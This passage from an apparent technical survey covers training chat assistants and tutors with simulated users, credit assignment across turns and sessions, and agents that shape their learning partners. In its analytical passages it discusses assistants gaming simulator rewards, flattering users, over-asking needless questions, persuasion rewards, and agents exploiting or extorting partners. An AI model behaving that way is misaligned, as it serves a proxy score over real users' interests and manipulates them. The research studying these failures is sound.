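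The benefit also depended on the task. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met many more checklist items than the one trained with the simplest role-player, but the difference in mathematics and coding was not significant. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. Tutoring depends more on dealing with the student, even in mathematics, because the tutor already knows the answer.

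The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of simulator affects how people receive the finished assistant. WildBench alone would be weaker evidence, because its tasks and the fine-tuned simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The test with people avoids that problem, since the participants came from elsewhere. But the team trained only one assistant with each simulator, so the confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs. The assistants were also small by current standards. Participants said only which reply they preferred at the time, which measures immediate approval, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned simulator would help an assistant learn to benefit people later.

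### Learning to please the simulator

The 20-point gain that disappeared with people is an example of the main danger of this method. If $J(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ would earn with real people, its return in simulation is

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Training raises the sum. It can do so by serving users better or by finding behaviour that the simulator rewards and people wouldn't.

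Suppose a simulated student replies "Yes, that makes sense" whenever the tutor asks whether an explanation was clear, and the judge counts this as a sign of learning. The tutor will learn to ask that question after every explanation, including bad ones. A real student might stay silent, say yes to end the conversation, or switch to another chatbot.

The error can also grow during training. The fine-tuned simulator in the May experiment learned from WildChat's records of how people responded to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As training changes the new assistant, its replies may become less like those in the records, and Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator's reactions may then become unrealistic. A tutor that switches from giving answers to giving hints would create this problem if the records contain few students responding to hints.

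Longer conversations give errors more time to accumulate. If a simulated conversation has a 5% chance of becoming unrealistic at each turn, 77% of five-turn conversations stay realistic throughout, but only about 5% of sixty-turn ones do. Suh and colleagues saw a related effect when the fine-tuned simulator played the user. Assistants' scores fell in later turns, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-player than for one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

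A developer can catch some overfitting to a simulator before involving people by testing the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used to train it. In the May experiment, this held-out simulator was fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from a different period and mostly with newer ChatGPT models. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8 with the held-out one, and the next-best assistant scored 76.8. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 73.0, down from 88.5 with the simulator used to train it. A large drop like this is a warning that the assistant has adapted to one simulator's habits. A small drop is less informative, because two simulators trained on similar records can share the same mistakes.

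Varied simulators help too, as the gains from real opening messages and personas suggest. Robotics researchers similarly vary friction and other conditions in simulation so that robots can cope with the real world. But variety alone isn't enough. Suh and colleagues note that a population of agents learning together can settle on private conventions that fail with people. They point to earlier work on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where agents trained with an imitation of human players could coordinate with real people.

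More real data can keep the simulator closer to how people behave. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulating only the next few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But the assistant then can't learn strategies that take longer to work. If the simulation stops after two turns, for example, a clarifying question may seem useless. They also suggest releasing the improved assistant to some real users and retraining the simulator on the new conversations, though this brings back part of the cost and risk that simulation was meant to avoid.

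For a tutor, those conversations would ideally come from real teaching. Ai2, a research institute, used real tutoring data to build TutorMoments, a benchmark for AI tutors. Ai2 argues that good tutoring depends on judging what a student needs at that moment, so a tutor should neither always give hints nor always withhold the answer. A simulator for training tutors would therefore need students who respond differently to the same hint depending on what they understand.

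### Simulating months of use

None of the simulators described here has passed a published test against real people over months. The May experiment trained on conversations of at most five turns, Persimmon's test lasts eight turns, and some of Ditto's tasks run to twenty. Wang and colleagues use messages from a person's earlier sessions, but only to make the next message sound like that person. They don't test whether the simulator predicts how the person changes.

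Chat logs alone can't test whether a simulator predicts long-term outcomes correctly. A model that predicts a student's next message very well may still fail to predict whether the student could solve the problem alone, because the logs rarely contain that information. For example, a simulator fine-tuned on a month of chats in which a student copied homework answers could reproduce the student's requests but generate an exam result with no basis in the data.

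Randomised trials with real students offer a better check. In the Turkish experiment, students with plain ChatGPT solved more practice problems but did worse on the later test. A team could put simulated students through the same lessons, with and without the assistant, and see whether both results appeared. The simulator would have to make its predictions before the team saw the real results, preferably for a trial that was still unpublished when the underlying language model was trained, because the model might otherwise repeat findings from its training data. If the simulator predicted the gain in practice but missed the lower test scores, a tutor trained with it would learn to hand out answers.

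## Assigning credit across a conversation and across sessions

Researchers can generate thousands of conversations with a simulator and score each one with a reward function, but they still need a way to determine which of the assistant's replies led to the score. This problem is called credit assignment.

Suppose a tutor and a student spend twenty turns on an algebra problem. The reward is 1 if the student then solves a similar problem alone and 0 otherwise. Most of the methods below build on the policy gradient, which adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

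$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{20} G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)\right].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes reply $y_t$ more likely. The return $G$ is in this case the single reward at the end, so all twenty replies get the same $G$.

This works on average, because replies that help turn up more often in successful conversations. But the pattern only shows over many conversations. If a good hint at turn 3 raises the student's chance of success from 50% to 55%, then 45% of conversations with the hint still fail and half of those without it succeed. Telling the two rates apart at two standard errors takes about 800 conversations of each kind, and the other nineteen turns also affect the outcomes.

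Longer tasks make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites software-engineering agents that averaged about 64 turns per task. If such an agent fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct actions afterwards get the same penalty as the wrong call.

### Critics and advantages

Some of this noise has nothing to do with the tutor. A strong student will probably succeed whatever the tutor writes, so a success with that student says little about the replies. Training can correct for this by comparing each result with what was likely anyway. It uses the advantage,

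$$A^\pi(x_t,y_t)=Q^\pi(x_t,y_t)-V^\pi(x_t).$$

$Q^\pi(x_t,y_t)$ is the expected return if the tutor gives reply $y_t$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(x_t)$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the replies the policy might give at that point.

Suppose a student would succeed 76% of the time after a hint and 61% of the time after being given the answer, and the tutor gives hints 60% of the time. Then $V$ is 0.70, the hint's advantage is +0.06 and the answer's is −0.09. Replacing $G$ with the advantage leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and removes much of the noise.

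Nobody knows $Q$ and $V$ exactly, so developers train a second model, the critic, to estimate them. PPO usually includes a critic, which makes learning steadier but adds its own errors. If the critic overrates long explanations, the tutor will learn to write them.

More data doesn't always fix a critic, because transcripts can leave out something that matters. Zhang proves that even the sign of the credit can be impossible to determine from text histories, actions and outcomes. Suppose a teacher judged students by their faces, gave hints to the confident half and answers to the struggling half, and everyone passed. Perhaps the confident students would have failed with answers, while the struggling ones would have passed either way. In that case, hints are better on average by 50 percentage points. Or perhaps the struggling students would have failed with hints, while the confident ones would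 have passed either way, in which case hints are worse by 50 points. If the students' messages looked alike, the records are identical in both cases. To find out which reply is better, the developer has to try both with comparable students.

### Comparing whole conversations

GRPO, which several of the simulator projects used, needs no critic, because each attempt's advantage comes from comparing it with the others in its group. Take four conversations about the same problem:

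| Conversation | What the tutor did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asked what the student had tried, then gave two hints | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| B | Gave one hint, then most of the solution | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| C | Explained the method at length | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | Asked what the student had tried, then gave the answer | 0.2 | −1.4 |

The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so A gets $(0.9-0.55)/0.25=1.4$. In the plain version, every word the tutor wrote gets +1.4 in A and −1.4 in D, including the opening question, which was the same in both. Over many groups, the opposite scores on the opening question cancel and the later replies determine what the model learns, but averaging them out requires extra conversations.

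Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If all four conversations score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the tutor learns nothing from them. If the scores are 0.585, 0.555, 0.545 and 0.515, the advantages are exactly those in the table, even though the gaps between scores are a tenth of the size and may be random variation in the judge's scoring. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) adjusts for this by weakening the update when most of a group succeeds and strengthening it when a rare attempt succeeds at a hard task. It also compares individual steps taken in similar situations. Its experiments used models of only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

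### Simulating ahead from each reply

Another answer is to try out a reply and see where it leads. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this as follows:

1. The assistant writes candidate replies to the conversation so far.
2. After each candidate, the assistant and a simulated user continue for up to $w$ more turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and knows the user's goal $g$.
3. A reward function scores each of the resulting conversations.
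4. The average score becomes the candidate's "multiturn-aware reward".
5. PPO or DPO makes the candidates with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation $c$ has three parts:

$$R^*(c\mid g)=R_{\text{task}}(c,g)-\min[\lambda\cdot\text{tokens}(c),\,1]+R_{\text{judge}}(c).$$

The first compares the finished work with a reference, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. The second penalizes length, at a rate set by $\lambda$. The third is a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, between 0 and 1.

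In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is complete code that also strips out common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. Both replies get a task score of zero when scored alone, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the scoring looks two or three turns ahead, the question gets a much higher reward, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

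Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three simulated tasks and compared it with the untrained model, with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions.

| Assistant | Similarity to target document (BLEU) | Code pass rate | Mathematics accuracy | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Untrained, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
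| CollabLLM with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| CollabLLM with DPO during live simulation | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper's main reported gain, 18.5% in task performance, is relative. The DPO version scored 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points higher than the prompted model. The rise in interactivity is larger but less informative, because the training reward included a rating of interactivity.

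In a separate comparison on the document task, training on the same three-part reward worked better when looking one, two or three turns ahead than when not looking ahead at all. Wu and colleagues recommend two turns as a compromise between results and computation. With eight turns, four candidates at each turn, three simulated futures per candidate and two turns per future, one conversation needs 192 simulated turns, while four complete conversations for GRPO would need 32.

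In another test, 201 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Ratings of the untrained model fell between turns 6 and 9, while CollabLLM's kept rising.

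This is encouraging, partly because Suh and colleagues later found that training against their simplest role-playing simulator, a prompted model like CollabLLM's, had no benefit with people. The two experiments differ in assistant size, reward and conversation length, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. The CollabLLM study also ended with the conversation, so it doesn't show whether anyone became a better writer.

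### A critic for turns and a policy for tokens

Simulating ahead is impractical when every extra turn is expensive. A critic can instead learn to predict how a conversation will end from the conversations already collected. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train a critic to judge whole replies and then use its judgements to train the model that writes them token by token. Each round works like this:

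1. The assistant holds some conversations and adds them to a store that also contains older ones.
2. For each stored turn, the critic adjusts its estimate $Q(x_t,y_t)$ towards $r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the conversation after the user's next message.
3. The critic adjusts $V$ towards the average $Q$ of replies that the current assistant would write.
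4. The assistant writes new replies to stored histories, and the critic gives each one an advantage.
5. The policy gradient uses that advantage as the reward for all the tokens in the reply.

Step 2 can assign credit before the conversation ends. If the student's chance of success was 0.70 before a hint and the critic estimates it at 0.80 after reading the student's next attempt, the hint immediately gets credit for about 0.10 (with no discounting). Old conversations can also be reused, because step 2 needs only the user's next message, whichever version of the assistant they were answering.

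Errors also accumulate over fewer steps when a critic judges whole replies. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error of a critic that judges single tokens is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. For 64 tokens and a discount factor of 0.95, that is about 7.6 times.

The main tests were small. In a game of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, a GPT-2 model trained with ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a level that took PPO more than 100,000. PPO improved steadily only when each update used at least 1,024 new games. A simpler baseline, which imitated the best 10% of recent games, learned quickly and then stopped improving. This hundredfold difference between ArCHer and PPO was measured with a small model answering the questions yes or no. A student is less predictable,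 which would make accurate estimates harder for the critic.

### Giving the critic the answer

A critic exists only during training, so it can use information the assistant will never have. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives its critic the finished solution. In the paper's main task, a simulated user wants a Python function of up to 50 lines but gives only a rough description. The assistant has ten rounds to ask questions and submit code, and succeeds if the code passes ten hidden tests.

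The critic is itself a language model. Its score for a reply is

$$A(x_t,y_t,c)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l\mid x_t,y_t^{1:l-1},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l\mid x_t,y_t^{1:l-1},c)},$$

where $c$ is the hidden solution, $y_t^l$ is the reply's token number $l$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the critic, not the assistant. Training takes two recorded conversations about the same task and adjusts the critic until the scores in the better one add up to more. Then, at each turn, the assistant writes 16 candidate replies without seeing $c$. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains on pairs with one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half. The whole procedure uses about 15,000 recorded conversations and needs no new ones.

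| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the hidden solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL without dividing by reply length | 3.6% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

GPT-4o also solved 40.4%. Without the hidden solution, SWEET-RL did worse than plain DPO on whole conversations, so its turn-by-turn critic helped only when it had that solution. SWEET-RL also trailed plain DPO when it had only 3,000 training examples.

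For a tutor, the hidden information could be a simulated student's misconceptions or the mark in a later test. A critic given the information that the student always drops minus signs can identify "Show me your second line" as a good request. It may also credit a lucky guess about minus signs, although guessing should work less well across many students with different misconceptions. With real students, the developer doesn't know the misconceptions either, so the later mark may be the only hidden information available.

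### Preferences between whole conversations

Some outcomes are easier to compare than to score. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ask a judge which of two complete conversations is better. They argue that rating single turns can mislead because a turn's quality depends on what happens afterwards. For example, a clarifying question can look worse than an answer until the rater sees how the assistant used the user's reply.

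Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization, replaces the expected return with an expected chance of winning. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the starting model,

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[P(\text{final conversation}\succ\pi')\mid x_t,y_t\right].$$

This is the probability that a judge will prefer the finished conversation to one that a comparison policy $\pi'$ held from the beginning. The assistant trains against itself, and Shani and colleagues prove that in simple settings this training converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The goal still makes sense when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no single numerical score can represent.

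The experiments used small T5 models in Education Dialogue, where a simulated teacher explains a topic to a simulated student. Training on whole conversations worked better than training on single turns, and training directly on preferences worked better than first fitting a reward model to them. A language model judged the lessons against written principles of good teaching. No student was tested on the material, so the results only show which lessons looked effective.

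*Regressing the Relative Future* gets credit for a single turn from the endings of two conversations. Its algorithm, REFUEL, picks a random turn, has the current assistant write two replies there and lets it finish both conversations with the simulated user. It then fits the new policy $\pi$ so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\approx r-r',$$

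where $r$ and $r'$ are the scores of the two finished conversations and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1, the first reply should become $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ times as likely relative to the second. Two replies that were equally likely would move to about 57 and 43 out of 100. There's no critic to train, and because the assistant writes the early turns itself, it practises on the situations that its own behaviour creates.

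### What came after the 2024 methods

ArCHer, REFUEL and the algorithm by Shani and colleagues date from 2024, and the field has grown quickly since. In a survey, Zhang counts 56 methods for language-model credit assignment from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 31 deal with agents that act over many steps, but Zhang doesn't rank them because their experiments differ too much.

Much of the newer work refines PPO or GRPO. *CAPO* (2026) describes two lines of research, one giving separate credit to each turn (as GiGPO and Turn-PPO do) and the other changing how far each update moves the policy. *CAPO* does both for complete actions. *VETTA* (October 2026) keeps ArCHer's division between turns and tokens but uses one shared critic to estimate both values. It reports strong results on four agent benchmarks. These methods mostly train agents to operate software, so we don't yet know how well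 they work with people.

An exception is *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to respond to people's emotions. Its simulated user already keeps a record of how they feel and how they regard the assistant, and the change after each reply serves as that reply's reward. If $e_t$ is the user's state after turn $t$ and nothing discounts later turns, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-e_{t-1})=e_T-e_0.$$

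Splitting the reward this way therefore gives quicker feedback without changing the overall goal. But if the goal is only that the user feels better at the end, the model can still reach it by flattering them.

### Warm-up, scoring and the choice of simulator

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices together. They built eight practice environments in which a model books travel, guesses what a user is thinking of or works out what a vague request means. They used five for training, including PersuadeGym, which rewards the model for changing the user's mind.

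Each environment gives small rewards as the model makes progress. Training collapsed when each turn received only the reward it had earned, because most turns earned nothing. A clarifying question, for example, gets no reward of its own even if it makes a later success possible. Qian and colleagues therefore tried GRPO with different ways of scoring a conversation and dividing the score among its turns.

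| Score for the conversation | Credit for each turn | Average result, 4B model | Average result, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Early rewards count more | Equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Early rewards count more | Higher if rewards follow soon | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Early rewards count more | Own reward, raised to at least 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.534 |

The method for scoring a conversation mattered more than the method for dividing credit among its turns, and dividing credit equally worked best. This is surprising, given how many ways of dividing credit researchers have proposed. It may mostly reflect the particular rules tested, which don't distinguish a useful question from an irrelevant one when neither receives a reward. The conversations also had at most 16 turns, and equal shares should become less useful as conversations get longer.

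Counting early rewards more is a drawback for teaching because it encourages a tutor to hurry. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, success at turn 2 counts as 0.90 and the same success at turn 8 counts as 0.48.

Before reinforcement learning, the models went through a supervised warm-up in which they imitated conversations where GPT-4o played both parts. The warm-up more than doubled some results, and models without it levelled off early. This fits the earlier point about exploration, since a model can't get credit for a good strategy it hasn't tried.

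Using GPT-4o as the simulator gave somewhat better results than using the cheaper Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o also simulated the user in the final tests, so some of its advantage may come from using the same model in training and testing. With real people, the 4B and 8B models both scored 78% in the guessing game, up from 61% and 56% when GPT-4o simulated the user. The people treated the game as cooperative and gave more generous clues. The test had only 41 items, and people who want help with a vague request may be less forthcoming than people playing a game.

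### Credit across sessions

A developer doesn't normally retrain the model for each user between Monday and Tuesday. If Tuesday's tutor behaves differently because of what happened on Monday, the difference has to come from text that it carries over. Memory therefore becomes part of the policy. The reply depends on the conversation $x_t$ and the saved notes $m_k$, and at the end of session $k$ the model writes the notes for the next one:

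$$y_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t,m_k),\qquad m_{k+1}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m_k,C_k),$$

where $C_k$ is the session's transcript. Writing a note is an action like any other, except that its consequences come entirely in later sessions.

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, built a benchmark in which simulated users work with an assistant over many sessions. Each of the 100 users has a personality and three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as giving short replies or offering several options. Users work through 20 problems from each of five sets, which cover mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge. With one problem per session and up to ten turns in each, this makes 10,000 sessions per assistant. The user keeps a draft answer and improves it only when a reply is both helpful and in the preferred style. Otherwise, the user complains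 about the style.

After each session, the assistant writes a reflection on what it learned about the user and updates its notes. To train the assistant to write better reflections, a judge model compares each one with the messages in which the user complained. The reward is higher if the reflection covers every preference in those messages and invents none. Correct formatting adds to the reward. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of several reflections on the same session.

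This reward is based on how completely the note records the complaints, not on whether the note helped later, so it can be calculated without waiting for the next session. The later sessions test the assumption that a complete record will help.

| Assistant | Problems solved | Complaints about style per session |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no memory | 36.2% | 2.67 |
| with memory | 35.2% | 2.62 |
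| with memory and trained reflections | 39.6% | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no memory | 34.0% | 2.63 |
| with memory | 35.5% | 2.11 |
| with memory and trained reflections | 36.8% | 1.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no memory | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| with memory | 46.4% | 1.96 |

Memory alone did not help Qwen, presumably because its notes were poor. Training improved both smaller models, though the main results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the models first had a supervised warm-up on reflections. With the 70-billion-parameter model, complaints fell fastest over the first five sessions. The model's notes also beat Mem0, which reached 43.3%. Mem0 is an existing memory system that tends to store facts about the task.

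Mehri and colleagues then had 19 people complete three sessions with each kind of assistant. On coding tasks, the median conversation took 8 turns in the first session, with or without memory. By the third session, it took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants found the memory less effective when the tasks mixed writing, mathematics and coding, and said that restating a preference still worked better than relying on the notes. They were also following preferences adopted for the study, so the results show that the assistant can remember instructions, but not whether it can work out what a person needs.

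If the student with nightly homework complains whenever the tutor withholds the answer, the resulting note would be "wants complete solutions", and the judge would reward it. The benchmark can't reveal the harm to the student's learning, because its users make progress only when the assistant follows their preferences, and those preferences never change.

A reward based on the notes' effects would be closer to the real aim. The developer could run the next simulated session twice from the same starting point, with a different note each time, and reward the note that led to the better unaided test result. This would apply REFUEL's comparison to sessions instead of turns. It would require at least one extra session per note, and many more if the benefit took weeks to appear.

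### Choosing a method and spotting failure

The experiments used different tasks, models and budgets, so the following choices are judgements and not the result of a direct contest.

| Situation | Reasonable starting point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few turns, cheap simulator | Supervised warm-up, then GRPO on whole conversations | Many complete conversations |
| About ten turns, with early questions that matter | Simulating ahead, or REFUEL | Extra simulated turns for each comparison |
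| Longer conversations, expensive simulator or real users | A critic for turns that reuses old data | Errors in the critic |
| Recorded conversations with known solutions or later results | A critic with access to that information, as in SWEET-RL | Enough data to train the critic |
| Recorded conversations with only better-or-worse judgements | DPO on pairs of whole conversations | Weak credit for single turns |
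| Many sessions | Training the notes, with later sessions as a check | Whole extra sessions |

Rising scores can hide several kinds of failure, such as conversations that get longer without getting better. Qian and colleagues count a model's turns up to the last one that earned a reward, which helps separate useful length from padding. Penalizing length also helps, but CollabLLM caps its penalty at 1, so a conversation that has reached the cap can continue without a larger penalty.

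Rewarding clarification also commonly leads models to ask needless questions. On a set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If only one question in ten were ambiguous, it would make about 5 useful requests for clarification and 25 needless ones per 100 questions. In the study with people, some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

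The assistant can also collapse into one style. When SWEET-RL's critic didn't divide by reply length, the assistant wrote shorter and shorter replies until it solved almost nothing. Milder cases, such as a tutor that opens every session with the same question, are harder to notice. With GRPO, a shrinking spread of scores within each group is a useful warning. It can mean that the model has stopped varying its replies or that it has mastered the task, and reading a few of the conversations usually shows which.

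## Learning with people and agents who adapt

Assigning credit to a reply is easier when its effect on users stays the same, but students adapt to an AI tutor. If asking "What's your first line?" before each hint works well at first, training makes the tutor ask it more often, until students notice that they can type something random and still get the hint.

Researchers call this kind of learning problem non-stationary, because the probabilities of what happens next change during training. Retraining on fresh data helps, but the tutor is then always fitting itself to last month's students. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, build the change into the model. In an ordinary Markov game, they argue, agents wrongly plan as if the others will keep their present policies. Their version gives each agent an update rule. For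 the agent's partner, this is

$$\theta^2_{t+1}\sim U^2(\cdot\mid\theta^2_t,\tau_t),$$

where $\theta^2_t$ stands for the partner's policy parameters and $\tau_t$ for what just happened. What just happened includes the first agent's action, so that action affects the partner's future behaviour as well as the present reward. An agent that takes this into account can try to influence what its partner learns.

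### Why two learners end up defecting

A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents each cooperate or defect. The table lists the first agent's reward, then the second's.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
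| First agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns an agent one point more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Repeating the game adds many other equilibria. In one of these, both agents play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Against tit-for-tat, the return is $-1/(1-\gamma)$ for always cooperating and $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for always defecting, so cooperation is better if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

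Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.96, high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agents were "naive learners": each improved its own return as if the other's policy were fixed. Over 50 training runs, their average reward was −1.98 a round, which corresponds to almost constant defection.

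Early in training, a partner's moves hardly depend on what the agent did in the last round, so defecting earns more reward and both agents learn to defect. Once both nearly always defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses a point each time. To escape, an agent has to make cooperation more rewarding for its partner, which naive learning doesn't take into account.

### Looking ahead to the partner's next lesson

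The method that Foerster and colleagues propose, LOLA, does consider it. Let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ be the first agent's expected return and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ the partner's. A naive learner changes $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA agent instead evaluates its own return after the partner has taken one learning step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

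where $\eta$ is the size of the partner's step. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The agent then works out how this changes with $\theta^1$. Foerster and colleagues keep only the effect that runs through the partner's step $\Delta\theta^2$, so the agent moves in the direction

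$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The first term is the naive learner's update. In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ gives the changes in the partner that would help the agent, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how the agent's behaviour affects what the partner will learn.

Suppose each agent's policy has one adjustable number, which sets how readily the agent returns cooperation. An agent loses 0.4 in reward per unit increase in its own number and gains 2 per unit increase in its partner's. Each unit increase in the agent's number also adds 0.5 to the partner's incentive to increase its own. With $\eta=1$, the LOLA direction is $-0.4+2\times0.5=+0.6$, so a LOLA agent becomes more cooperative, whereas a naive learner would follow only the $-0.4$ term and become less so.

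Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. In another test, a LOLA agent played a naive learner and scored −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54. Both did better than naive learners playing each other, although the LOLA agent improved more.

The basic version of LOLA requires access to its partner's policy parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from the partner's moves in the Coin Game. In this game, a red and a blue agent each get a point for any coin they take, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, compared with about 60% when they used estimates.

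LOLA also looks only one step ahead and treats the partner as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting itself. In the game of chicken, where each driver loses 100 points in a crash, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because neither would swerve. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same behaviour, in which each agent presses ahead as if the partner will comply. Its remedy includes a term that LOLA leaves out of its calculation.

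### Shaping without LOLA's assumptions

The chicken result comes from Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, whose own method treats the partner's learning as a second game built on top of the first:

1. The shaper and its partner play an episode, such as one long repeated prisoner's dilemma.
2. The partner updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.
3. The shaper looks at both policies, or at a record of the episode, and chooses its own policy for the next one.
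4. After 100 episodes, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the shaper's choices more likely if its total return was high.

The shaper doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule or rewards, or calculate second derivatives, which are noisy. It can also give up reward for many episodes if the partner's later behaviour makes up for it.

Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged −0.51 a round. The learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between defecting and a policy close to extortion. Extortion makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner but gives the shaper most of the benefit. The learner adjusted gradually, so it was always adapting to a policy the shaper was about to abandon.

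To train shapers that could face each other, Lu and colleagues started with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other shapers. These pairs settled close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. Shapers also appeared to exploit LOLA under the better of two training procedures, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Under the other procedure, the two nearly tied at about −1.0 each, so the result against LOLA is less certain than the one against naive learners.

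The shaper needs a lot of practice, with thousands of partners that each learn over 100 episodes and then start again. To train a tutor this way, the partners would have to be simulated students who change realistically over months.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid imagining the partner's learning steps altogether. They make two assumptions: each agent learns to maximise its own return, and it chooses an action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's expected return. A larger $\beta$ means that the agent favours its better actions more strongly. Under these assumptions, shaping comes down to replacing the usual advantage in PPO with

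$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

Here $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the agent's and the partner's advantages at step $t$. The sum measures how well the agent has done in the interaction so far. Training favours actions that also help the partner if the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the partner if it has done badly.

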